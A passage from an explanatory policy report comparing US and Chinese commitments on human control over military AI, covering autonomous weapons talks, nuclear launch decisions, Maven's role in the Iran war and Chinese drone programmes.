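In early September 2026 the convention's expert group agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons much more broadly than China's five features do. Dutch Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen announced that 128 countries had accepted it, according to Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The group's chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, later told a preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its report by consensus, according to the United Nations' record of the meeting. Neither China nor the United States blocked the report.

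Under the draft definition, a lethal autonomous weapon can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by its operator. Before the group adopted this part, In den Bosch explained that it depends on what a system "is capable of", not on its purpose or main function, according to a United Nations transcript. The Pentagon's definition depends partly on intended use. The Altius drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone but leaves the final decision to an operator, so it could count as autonomous under the draft definition and semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's.

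However, the two definitions agree on target groups. According to In den Bosch, a "specific group of targets" means one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have chosen themselves, much as in Directive 3000.09, so the swarm would be autonomous under both texts. China has thus joined a consensus on a definition closer to the American directive than to its own 2022 paper.

This doesn't mean that China has agreed to ban the swarm, because the definition sets out which weapons the text covers, whereas the five features were supposed to identify which to prohibit. The draft's prohibitions are also broader than China's. One covers weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law of war requires, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026). If the drones often mistook lorries for rocket launchers, an officer who sent them into a busy town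 might break this rule, even if the drones had a recall command and could not learn in flight.

China may have found such a rule easy to accept because the law of war already forbids indiscriminate attacks. Turkey put a similar reading on record before the text was adopted, saying that the "must" provisions reflected existing obligations. It added that the references to human judgment and control did not require constant direct human control.

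The draft text also combines American and Chinese vocabulary. A December 2025 version, CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2026), refers to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which joins the Pentagon's preferred word, "judgment", with China's, "control". The qualifier "context-appropriate" leaves room for both countries to continue their current practice. Human Rights Watch (2026) still valued the draft's more specific provisions on the human role, including oversight by a "responsible chain of command".

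The convention's members then held a review conference in Geneva, which began on 16 November. It ended on 21 November, two days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, with an agreement to continue the talks for two more years, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The countries aim to develop rules by 2028. The Singaporean broadcaster CNA (2026) reported that opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia, weakened the agreement and left open whether any rules would be binding.

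American diplomats were resisting firmer international rules on autonomous weapons in the same week that Bessent announced an understanding about humans and military AI. These positions are compatible if the administration accepts a general principle but does not want a treaty to define it.

### What China means by "human control"

China and the United States had also declined to join a declaration at the third international summit on responsible military AI, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Of the 85 countries that took part, 35 signed, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. Both countries had endorsed the first summit's call to action in 2023. Of the two, only the United States endorsed the 2024 summit's document in Seoul, which also addressed nuclear weapons.

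Li Chijiang, a foreign ministry arms control official, led China's delegation in A Coruña. He said countries should give up their "obsession with absolute military advantage" and ensure that relevant weapon systems "always remain under human control". He again called for tiered management and said China would continue to advance military intelligentization but would not enter an AI arms race.

The foreign ministry's account of Li's remarks does not explain why China refused to sign. Jin Liang, a reporter for the state-run *Beijing Daily*, suggested that China found "responsible use" too vague and feared that the rules would preserve the West's technological lead. Jin also acknowledged that China was catching up quickly and wanted room to develop and deploy its own military AI. This last reason supports the critics' interpretation of the five-feature test, although Jin does not speak for the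 government.

Jin thought both countries also doubted that anyone could verify compliance, and considered the declaration too general to deal with specific dangers such as autonomous weapons. China's own promise of human control is no more specific than many principles in such declarations, so vagueness alone cannot explain its refusal.

In Shenzhen, Xi reportedly said the two countries should "ensure that AI always remains under human control", which closely resembles what Li said nine months earlier. The main difference is that Li was talking about weapon systems and Xi about AI in general. The similarity is further evidence that Xi was repeating an established Chinese position.

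The 2022 paper is the best available guide to what China means by "human control". Under its definition, people must be able to use a weapon safely and reliably and suspend it at any time, but an officer does not have to approve each target. If Xi meant the same thing, a promise of human control would be stricter than Bessent's word "involved". The officer who drew the square for the swarm was involved, but human control would also require an operator to have a working recall command throughout the mission.

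Bessent's second clause, against autonomy in major military actions, has no clear equivalent in these Chinese texts. The 2022 paper allows a high degree of autonomy in any acceptable weapon and does not distinguish between major and minor actions, so the same test would apply to 40 drones hunting launchers and 4,000 drones starting an invasion. If Xi accepted the second clause as Bessent reported it, he went further than his diplomats had in public.

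## What has each country said about AI and the decision to use nuclear weapons?

On 16 November 2024, two years before Shenzhen, Xi met President Joe Biden during the APEC summit in Lima, Peru. They agreed on the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before, according to the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024).

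### The Lima statement and the Seoul document

The Lima statement is better documented than the Shenzhen understanding because both governments reported it in writing. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that China's official summary echoed the American sentence on nuclear weapons. *Reading between the lines*, published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, compares the two readouts. It finds that the American one mostly resembled the readout from the previous year's meeting and identifies the nuclear sentence as the one notable development.

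The statement is short and does not define human control or set up any way to check it. It covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not detecting an attack, preparing options or carrying out an order. On military AI in general, Biden and Xi agreed only that their countries should develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner", a commitment so general that it would rule out little.

Both leaders gave up little by making the promise, since neither is likely to want a machine to take over his most important power. But American officials had been asking for it. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, urged China and Russia to match a commitment to human control that the United States, Britain and France had already made.

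In September 2024, two months before Lima, China took part in the Seoul summit on responsible military AI but did not endorse its closing document. About 60 countries, including the United States, did. The document called for human control and involvement in all actions critical to *informing* and *executing* decisions on nuclear weapons. This would include an officer's judgment of whether a radar signal is a missile, a task the Lima statement does not mention.

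So China could reject the Seoul document and accept the Lima statement without contradicting itself. But it may have done so for reasons other than the difference in wording. The Seoul document covered many other subjects, and China may have preferred a sentence it had negotiated directly with Washington.

### One person decides in the United States

Only the president can order a US nuclear strike, and no one else has to agree. This authority comes from the president's role as commander-in-chief and from procedures that go back to the Truman administration, not from a statute. The president would normally confer with the defense secretary and senior commanders, who can advise against a strike. The president would choose from prepared options and use a code to prove their identity. Officers would then send a short coded order to the crews of missiles, submarines or bombers. In an underground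 missile launch centre, two officers have to check the order and turn their keys together.

Sole authority means that a human makes the decision, but it does not cover the people and equipment that supply the president with information. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration's public statement of nuclear policy, promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. That standard is much stricter than the one Directive 3000.09 sets for conventional weapons.

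### What Congress has added

Congress wrote a narrower version of the commitment into the defence act for fiscal 2025, which became law in December 2024. *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, reproduces the text, which makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". These safeguards include the principle of requiring "positive human actions", such as turning a launch key, to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. They also include validating communications from command authorities, which is how a crew would recognise a forged order.

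Section 1638 sets no penalty and creates no procedure for checking compliance. It presupposes that the president makes the decision and requires human action only in carrying it out. The advocacy group Encode, which helped develop the provision, wrote in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the section keeps final authorization "firmly under human control". That is a fair description of the section's purpose, but it overstates what the text requires. The section also encourages some uses of AI, which Congress thought could help secure early warning networks and make planning more efficient.

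The defence act for fiscal 2026 does not appear to have changed this rule. Neither Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold's summary of the act's major AI provisions (*The NDAA*, 2026) nor the Federation of American Scientists' summary of its notable nuclear ones (*What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*) lists a provision on AI in launch decisions. Congress was more concerned with developing nuclear weapons faster, and it created a programme to produce new or modified ones in five years instead of the usual 10 to 15.

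The Senate Armed Services Committee's bill for fiscal 2027 would go further than Section 1638. It would prohibit the use of AI and autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", Liang reports. Members of both parties proposed such a ban in 2023. The ban would change little about how a president orders a strike today, but a future president could not let software make the decision unless Congress changed the law.

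The committee's ban would not prevent the military from using AI to choose nuclear targets. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, proposed banning that too in a separate bill on 2 June. Congress had not enacted the fiscal 2027 defence bill by 3 December.

### Did the commitment survive Trump's change of policy?

The framework issued with Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI and national security forbade agencies to remove the human from the loop in nuclear decisions, in nearly the same words as the 2022 review. NSPM-11 ended that ban when it rescinded Biden's memorandum in June 2026, but a president cannot repeal Section 1638 with a memorandum.

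The Trump administration had also made the commitment itself, in a May 2026 national report for a conference reviewing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" in all cases, both in informing and in carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use, according to Arms Control Association's *Engaging the Younger Generations*.

The May report came out before the rescission, so it cannot show on its own that the commitment survived. In August, Admiral Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, told reporters that the United States had not changed its declaratory policy, meaning what it says publicly about its nuclear weapons (Breaking Defense, 2026). He was discussing a new review of nuclear strategy, not AI, so his remark is only indirect support. The commitment most likely still stands, because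 the administration restated it weeks before NSPM-11 and does not appear to have withdrawn it since.

The 2026 wording is slightly looser than the 2022 wording, which committed to a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing a decision. The 2026 sentence, as quoted by the Arms Control Association, leaves out "all actions critical to". It could be read as requiring only one person somewhere in the process, though the drafters may only have meant to shorten it.

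A future change in US policy might attract little attention. As of August, the most recent formal nuclear posture review was from 2022 (Arms Control Association, *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, 2026). Assistant Secretary of Defense Robert Kadlec told a House subcommittee in March that the Pentagon is conducting a less formal "nuclear strategy review" instead (Liang, *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*, 2026). Existing law requires the president to report changes in nuclear employment strategy 60 days before making them, but it ties that duty to a full posture review. The House Armed Services Committee wants to extend the requirement to similar reviews (Liang, *U.S. Congress Committees Seek New Nuclear Systems*, 2026).

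### China's nuclear command

The Central Military Commission commands China's nuclear forces, and only the top leadership can order them to fire. Because Xi has the final say in the commission, an order would almost certainly have to come from him. Outsiders do not know whether other Party leaders would have to agree, or who would decide if he were dead or out of contact.

Since its first nuclear test in 1964, China has promised never to be the first to use nuclear weapons, at any time or under any circumstances. It repeated this promise in its November 2025 white paper on arms control. The United States has made no such promise. If China keeps its word, Xi would face the decision to use nuclear weapons only after another country had launched a nuclear attack.

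For decades, China kept most of its warheads apart from its missiles and planned to absorb an attack before retaliating, perhaps days later. This left a Chinese leader plenty of time to decide, so faster computers would not have made much difference.

The Pentagon thinks China is moving towards an "early warning counterstrike", in which it would fire while the enemy's missiles were still in the air. In its December 2025 report on the Chinese military, the Pentagon wrote that China's warning satellites can reportedly detect a long-range missile within 90 seconds of launch. An alert would reach a command centre within three or four minutes. The Pentagon also thought China had probably loaded more than 100 missiles into its new silo fields.

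China has not confirmed that it has adopted this posture, but scholars at the PLA's Academy of Military Science argued in 2013 that China could launch once it had confirmed an enemy nuclear launch, and that this would be consistent with its no-first-use policy. If China launched because of a false alarm, however, it would be the first to use nuclear weapons, even though its leaders believed they were following the policy.

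### AI in early warning and planning

A country that wants to launch on warning might also want AI, because faster analysis would give its leaders more time to decide. Suppose an enemy missile takes 30 minutes to arrive. The alert reaches a command centre after 4 minutes, analysts need 6 to assess it, officers need 5 to connect the country's leaders, and the forces need 7 to receive an order and launch. These steps take 22 minutes, which leaves the leaders 8 minutes to decide. If software cut the assessment from 6 minutes to 2, the leaders would have 12 minutes.

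In this case AI would give people more time for the decision. But a missile from a nearby submarine might arrive in 15 minutes, and the same steps would take 18 even with the faster software. The country could accept that some of its missiles would not launch in time and rely on submarines and mobile launchers to retaliate later. Or it could try to save more time by removing people from the process, which might break the Lima statement, depending on which people it removed.

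Faster assessment is useful only if it is accurate. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had misidentified sunlight reflecting off clouds as missile launches. Nobody has data from a real nuclear missile attack, so developers would have to train an AI warning system on simulations and missile tests. These might not include the unusual conditions that cause a false alarm.

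AI could also weaken an existing safeguard. The US military tries to confirm an attack with two different kinds of sensor, usually infrared satellites and ground radars. Suppose each kind produces a convincing false alarm on one day in 1,000, for unrelated reasons. Both would give false alarms on the same day once in a million days, or about once in 2,700 years. If one AI program interpreted the data from both, a single error could make them appear to agree. In the worst case, false confirmations would be as common as false alarms from one sensor, or about one every three years. Engineers could reduce this risk by using separately developed programs and letting officers see the original data.

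AI could also help plan a nuclear strike. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon official leading the strategy review, wants more "rational nuclear options" for a regional war, Breaking Defense reported. Such a war could change quickly, and staff might use AI to revise the options. The president would still choose, but the AI could influence the choice by leaving out an option or underestimating how many people another would kill.

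General Anthony Cotton, who led US Strategic Command before Correll, said in October 2024 that AI would improve decision-making on nuclear weapons but that people must never let it make the decisions for them. The American human-in-the-loop commitment allows AI to assist but requires a person to take part in critical steps such as confirming an attack. China does not appear to have published an equivalent rule for its warning centres.

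### Does the Shenzhen formula repeat the Lima statement?

Bessent's wording covers far more decisions than the Lima statement. AsiaOne quoted him as saying "any military decisions" and "major military actions", which include conventional war. Biden and Xi had agreed only to be prudent and responsible there. Bessent's wording also covers nuclear weapons, because a nuclear strike is a major military action.

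The first clause of Bessent's formula is weaker than the Lima statement on the nuclear decision itself. The Lima statement requires human *control* over the decision, while Bessent's clause describes AI making a decision in which humans are *involved*. His second clause, which opposes autonomy in major actions, makes up for most of the difference. The table applies these texts, and the American commitment as the 2022 review worded it, to four hypothetical uses of AI.

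| Use of AI | Lima statement | US human-in-the-loop commitment | Shenzhen formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program decides to launch and does so | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| A leader orders a program in advance to retaliate if it detects nuclear explosions | Unclear | Forbidden | Probably forbidden |
| A program tells the leader that an attack is real, and no analyst checks | Allowed | Forbidden | Unclear |
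| A program drafts options, staff check them and the leader chooses | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The leader in the second case made a decision, perhaps years earlier, so a government could claim that a human controlled the launch. But nobody would judge whether the program was right about the explosions. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for a similar purpose. According to people who worked on it, a small crew in a bunker still had to send the final launch order. Bessent's second clause probably forbids a version of Perimeter without the crew, because the program would fire autonomously.

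The third case depends on whether confirming an attack counts as a "military decision". If it does, the formula requires a human to be involved in the confirmation, so it also covers early warning, which the Lima statement leaves out. If it doesn't, the leader's later decision is enough to satisfy both texts.

Neither government appears to have explained publicly how the Shenzhen understanding relates to the Lima statement. The Shenzhen declaration with Putin could have done so, since it covers nuclear risks, but it leaves AI out. The Lima statement is a political commitment, so Biden's affirmation of it does not legally bind Trump. The Trump administration's May report makes a promise only about American forces, and it does not show whether Trump still regards human control as a rule that the United States shares with China. Xi affirmed the Lima statement himself, and his reported words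 in Shenzhen, that AI should remain "under human control", are closer to it than Bessent's are.

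## How much are US and Chinese forces already leaving to machines?

On the public record, neither the United States nor China lets a machine decide to use nuclear weapons. Both have let machines fire conventional weapons for decades, mainly to protect ships. American software now also does much of the target-finding and attack planning, although the Pentagon insists that people make the final decisions. China is seeking AI for planning and has displayed many uncrewed weapons. It has not used these weapons in a war, and it has released little about which of them can choose their own targets.

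### Defensive weapons that fire automatically

The most automated weapons are among the oldest. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy has used since 1980, shoots at missiles that have got past a ship's other defences. In automatic mode, a single gun performs every step of the kill chain, from searching for and tracking objects to identifying threats, aiming, firing and checking whether it has hit. The crew decides when to switch on this mode and can make the gun hold fire.

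Phalanx can fire without an officer approving each shot because there is so little time to stop a missile. It is effective to roughly 1,500 metres, and a missile flying at 300 metres per second covers that distance in five seconds. An officer could easily take that long to approve the shot. In January 2024 a missile fired by Yemen's Houthi movement reportedly came within about a mile of the destroyer USS Gravely before the ship's Phalanx shot it down.

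Aegis, the combat system on US destroyers and cruisers, directs longer-range interceptors and gives the captain more choice over how much to automate. In its more manual modes, the computer tracks incoming objects and recommends shots, and a sailor fires. In its most automatic mode, it launches interceptors at anything that meets conditions the crew has set, such as a fast object flying low towards the ship from a certain direction. The crew can still block firing with a switch. The Navy calls these conditions "doctrine", but they are computer settings that a crew can change during a voyage.

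Chinese warships carry comparable guns, the Type 730 and the newer Type 1130, which can also search, track and fire automatically. The PLA does not publish its rules on when crews may use that mode. But Chinese crews have no more time to react than American ones, so an officer probably does not always have to approve each burst.

Both countries therefore already let machines choose what to shoot at, as long as the targets are incoming weapons. Automated defences have sometimes hit friendly aircraft. Cheap drones are increasing demand for such defences on land. On 5 November Hegseth told officials to record any delay or refusal of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction", according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). His memo concerns how quickly the Pentagon buys and approves these weapons, and does not appear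 to address how much they may do without an operator.

### Maven in the war with Iran

The Maven Smart System is targeting and planning software made by the American company Palantir. It grew out of a 2017 Pentagon project to pick out objects in drone video. US forces relied on it heavily in Operation Epic Fury, the air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Maven is a decision-support system, so Directive 3000.09 normally doesn't cover it.

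*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how Maven helps with nearly every step of the kill chain. Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. It can list possible targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by importance. It then identifies the American unit best placed to strike each one and proposes a direction of attack and a munition. An officer selects the target and proposed strike by clicking on a screen, and a separate unit carries out the attack. Afterwards, Maven can review damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes.

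The officer's approval is the main human step in this sequence. Commanders used to consult eight or nine separate systems before reaching that step, according to Cameron Stanley, who runs the Pentagon's AI office.

US forces also used other AI systems with Maven. Patricia Brennan, a US Air Force officer, writes in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* that Anthropic's Claude served as a "reasoning layer" inside Maven. Lattice, made by the weapons company Anduril, combined sensor data and supported autonomous operations. Claude was still in use when the war began, although Trump had told agencies to stop using it the day before. AI also cut the time to get intelligence to aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, according to the head of Air Force Special Operations Command. That software warned pilots of threats, and the pilots decided what to do.

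US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. That is an average of about 342 a day, or one every four minutes or so. Many people can check targets at once, so the average doesn't show how long anyone spent on each one. If each review took 30 minutes, 342 targets would require 171 hours of work a day, or about 21 people working eight-hour shifts.

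People also reviewed many targets before the war. The US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, keeps a list of fixed targets, compiled over decades and checked by military lawyers. Former officials told Albergotti (2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*) that people look at each of these targets again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. The White House's count of 13,000 included 1,450 targets in Iran's defence industry, and analysts have time to study factories because they don't move.

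People have far less time to review a strike on a mobile missile launcher, and Albergotti reports that the military mostly designed its AI to find unknown or moving targets. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, probably had such cases in mind when he called the time for human review "exceedingly small" in O'Connor (2026), *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. The Pentagon has not published how long reviewers took or how often they rejected Maven's proposals. The rejection rate would be especially useful, because a rate near zero could mean that reviewers contribute little, though it could also mean that the recommendations are very good.

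Political leaders decided to start the war and to continue it. Maven could influence those decisions only indirectly, for instance by making a large campaign look easy. By July, Central Command's leader, Admiral Brad Cooper, had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, but the fighting continued.

The military has since made Maven a routine tool. The number of users grew from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In March the deputy defense secretary, Steve Feinberg, told the department to make Maven a "program of record", which gives it a regular place in the budget.

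### What happened in Minab?

On the first day of the war, a missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. American officials have told reporters that the United States was responsible. The strike is the best-documented case of how people and software may have shared in choosing a target in Iran, but reports conflict on what the software did.

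Albergotti's sources blamed people. The school stood inside an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound and had once been part of the base. Analysts missed signs in satellite images that the site had changed, including new walls and a separate entrance. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a *Los Angeles Times* report that one analyst had noticed changes there years earlier. That analyst's note never reached the people choosing targets because the computer systems were not connected.

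Later reports described a larger role for the software. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said he believed a person had made the final decision, but he did not run this campaign.

These accounts can all be true. Analysts may have put the compound on a list years ago, Maven may have ranked it highly from that list, and an officer may have approved it without knowing about the school. In that case, people carried out the first and last steps without catching the error. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by late November, O'Connor reports, so nobody outside can confirm this sequence.

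Central Command responded by tightening its targeting procedures and expanding its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul*. This is a sensible use of the technology, since software can compare thousands of old and new satellite images. But a machine may now help check targets that another machine proposed, and both could rely on the same outdated database.

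There is little evidence yet that Maven has made strikes safer for civilians. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no sign that the US military's early use of AI in Somalia reduced civilian harm. Harm rose when the technology arrived, but the Trump administration had also loosened the rules for strikes there in 2017, so the software may not have caused the rise.

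### The Pentagon's AI strategy

On 9 January 2026, seven weeks before the war, Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the whole Department of War (2026). He ordered the department to become an "AI-first" force and set up seven lead projects, each of which had to show results to users within six months.

Two of the projects are directly relevant to the human role. Swarm Forge brings elite units and technology companies together to test new ways of fighting with AI. Agent Network develops AI agents for what the strategy describes as "battle management and decision support", "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". "Support" suggests that a person decides, but "execution" could mean that agents carry out a strike, and the public text does not set a point at which a person must approve.

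Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how well an AI's behaviour matches what people want from it. He told the AI office to measure how quickly the lead projects deploy their systems, and he wanted soldiers to have new commercial models within 30 days of their public release. That leaves testers little time to learn how a new model fails, which matters more for a program that recommends targets than for one that summarises documents.

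The strategy also created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute. Hegseth listed testing among the possible obstacles. Directive 3000.09 is Pentagon policy, so on a broad reading the board could waive parts of it, but a narrower reading is more natural because the directive has its own waiver procedure. The strategy doesn't mention the directive, though the strategy's classified annex might settle whether the board can waive it.

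None of this removed the existing rules on human judgment, but the Pentagon now measures programme managers on speed and use. A manager who adds a human checkpoint that slows a system down will look worse unless someone also counts the mistakes the checkpoint prevents.

### More drones and a new command

In late 2025 the Pentagon created the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group to buy and develop uncrewed weapons, with an initial budget of $225 million. For fiscal 2027 the administration asked for roughly $54 billion, 240 times as much, according to CSIS. Congress can cut that request, and funding does not guarantee that weapons will arrive on time. Replicator, the programme the group replaced, aimed to field thousands of cheap drones by August 2025 and reportedly delivered hundreds.

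Uncrewed weapons are not necessarily autonomous. In the Iran war, US forces used LUCAS, a cheap one-way attack drone modelled on Iran's Shahed. Central Command has described LUCAS as able to operate autonomously, but that description could also fit a drone that flies itself to coordinates a person chose, as cruise missiles have done for decades. Such a drone navigates and strikes, while people and their software find and choose the target and assess the damage.

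CSIS thinks nobody has yet fielded a drone that can take a general goal, plan its own route, find a target and decide how to strike it. It thinks Russia has come closest with a drone called the V2U, though the same CSIS paper describes Russia as already fielding "fully autonomous systems". Most drones still depend on a radio link. A typical strike with one small drone in Ukraine takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone watching the sensors and a commander who decides whether to attack.

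These staffing numbers are a reason to expect more autonomy if the funding arrives. At three people per drone, an attack by 1,000 drones would need 3,000 people. The Pentagon could launch fewer at a time, but it is buying cheap drones so that it can use many together. It could also automate the flying and leave target selection to people, which would save much of the labour without creating an autonomous weapon as the directive defines it.

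The Pentagon also plans a new headquarters for these forces. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Each service will set up its own part of it (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

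A memo of 30 November, 11 days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, set the timetable. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, lists the main dates:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Send instructions to the joint force and direct the services to create careers in robotics |
| 31 December 2026 | Confer with Congress on the command's powers to buy equipment and act partly like a separate service |
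| 7 January 2027 | Send Trump the Pentagon's choice of commander |
| 1 October 2027 | Reach "initial operational capability", the point at which the command can begin its work |

A new combatant command with these powers needs legislation. If Congress doesn't act, the memo's authors expect Hegseth to delegate powers he already has.

Despite the command's name, its approved mission does not specify how autonomous its weapons will be. Its task is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and to win "the cost exchange", which means making an enemy spend more than the United States does. Remotely piloted drones would fit that description as well as drones that pick their own targets. Directive 3000.09 would apply to the new command as it does to the rest of the Pentagon. The command could therefore become very large without conflicting with either clause of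 Bessent's formula, or it could become the main place where a conflict arises.

### What China has shown, ordered and claimed

Chinese forces have not fought a major war since 1979, so there is no Chinese equivalent of the reporting on Maven in Iran. Most of the public evidence about China comes from parades, state television, company displays and purchasing notices. The table separates weapons in service from those that China has only demonstrated, ordered or claimed.

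| System | Best public evidence | What the machine does | Where a person acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 730 and 1130 ship guns | In service | Every step, in automatic mode | Switches the mode on and can presumably stop it |
| Swarm of 200 drones | Demonstrated on state television | Flies in formation and divides up tasks | One soldier supervises, with an unclear role in choosing targets |
| GJ-11 stealth attack drone | Demonstrated in flight with crewed fighters | Flies, and probably searches for targets | Unclear |
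| Jiutian carrier drone | First flight demonstrated, release of a swarm claimed | Carries smaller drones to the battlefield | Unclear |
| Robot dogs | Tendered | Scout in packs and clear explosives | Unclear |
| Planning software using DeepSeek | Tendered, with performance claimed | Compares possible plans | Presumably chooses the plan |

On 3 September 2025 the PLA held a large parade in Beijing with separate formations of uncrewed systems for land, sea and air. They included stealthy attack aircraft, drones meant to fly beside crewed fighters, robotic ground vehicles, small boats, a mine-laying system and very large underwater vehicles. Trucks carried the aircraft past the spectators. The parade is good evidence that China has built the hardware and wants others to know it, but observers could learn almost nothing about the software from it.

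Some of the aircraft have since appeared in flight, including the GJ-11, which China's air force showed flying alongside a J-20 stealth fighter in a video released in November 2025. The video shows that the drone can keep formation, which is useful but far short of deciding what to attack. The fighter's pilot or an operator on the ground might have been directing it, or it might have been following a route planned before take-off.

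China is also working on two kinds of drone carrier. The Sichuan, an amphibious assault ship that began sea trials in November 2025, has an electromagnetic catapult that could launch large drones. The Jiutian, an aircraft with a wingspan of 25 metres, first flew in December 2025. State media had said it could release around 100 small drones in the air, but the first flight did not test this. Both carriers would bring drones closer to a target, but they do not affect whether a person or a machine chooses it.

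The swarms are more relevant to the human role. In 2020 a Chinese state-owned company showed a truck launching small drones from a rack of 48 tubes. In January 2026 state television reported that one soldier could control more than 200 drones, which would divide reconnaissance, distraction and attack among themselves. One person cannot steer 200 aircraft, so the swarm must do most of its own flying and coordination. The soldier might still choose the targets by marking each vehicle on a screen, leaving the swarm to decide only which drone hits which vehicle.

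That soldier would probably have little time to consider each target. If the 200 drones found 40 vehicles within 10 minutes, the soldier would have 15 seconds for each, even with nothing else to do. The broadcast was publicity, filmed under conditions the PLA chose, so it doesn't show how the swarm would cope with an enemy's jamming or decoys.

### Chinese purchases of commercial AI

Purchasing records give a better idea of what the PLA wants from software. Reuters reported in October 2025 that about a dozen PLA tenders that year had mentioned DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose language models anyone can download, and only one had mentioned Qwen, Alibaba's rival model. A PLA unit can run a downloaded model on its own computers, so DeepSeek is less able than Anthropic to restrict how military customers use its models.

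Reuters also found a November 2024 tender for the robot dogs, but could not establish whether anyone had supplied them. Procurement records often leave this unclear, because a tender is a request that the PLA may cancel or fill with something less capable, and a later contract proves only that someone agreed to build the product.

Companies and universities have made bolder claims. In February 2025, the state-owned arms maker Norinco presented a vehicle that it said used DeepSeek and could carry out support tasks on its own at 50 kilometres an hour. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours. A computer can certainly run many simple simulations quickly, but the comparison looks like advertising, because 48 hours would give planners only about 17 seconds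 per scenario, too little time to study a battle.

In these examples, language models would be used mainly for the early steps of the kill chain and for planning, as Claude was inside Maven. They would read reports, suggest what an enemy might do and compare options. They are poorly suited to guiding a missile in its last seconds, because smaller, specialised programs can recognise targets faster.

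Chinese military researchers have also used American models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, to train AI for defence, according to a July report (Baptista, 2026, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*). This suggests that the two militaries' planning tools may have more in common than their rules do, though it doesn't indicate whether Chinese officers have to approve what the tools propose.

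The latest edition of the Pentagon's annual report on Chinese military power appears to be the one from December 2025, which called China's recent buildup "historic", according to Noury (2025), in *China’s military buildup makes US increasingly vulnerable, DOD says*. The report discusses Chinese work on AI for uncrewed systems, intelligence analysis and decision-making, but it does not appear to identify a Chinese weapon that chooses its own targets in an attack. The Pentagon has no reason to play down such a weapon, so either it doesn't know of one or it is keeping what it knows classified.

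### Autonomy as a software setting

A drone might recognise a rocket launcher, draw a box around it on a soldier's screen and wait for the soldier to tap before diving. An engineer could turn it into an autonomous weapon with a small change to the program that removes the wait. The drone would look the same at a parade, in a satellite photograph and probably in a video of the strike.

*Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman 2026), a study of whether the PLA is ready for battle, draws on accounts from military personnel and officials from the United States, Japan, India and elsewhere who have encountered Chinese forces at sea, in the air and on land. These witnesses can judge how well a Chinese crew handles its ship, but they cannot see whether the ship's computer would wait for an order before firing.

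The terms for autonomy are ambiguous in both Chinese and English. The Chinese word *zizhu*, which writers use for autonomous weapons, also describes technology that China developed independently. A purchasing notice for a *zizhu* system may therefore refer to a drone that acts by itself or to one without foreign parts. American officials and companies often use "autonomous" for any drone that can fly without a pilot's constant attention.

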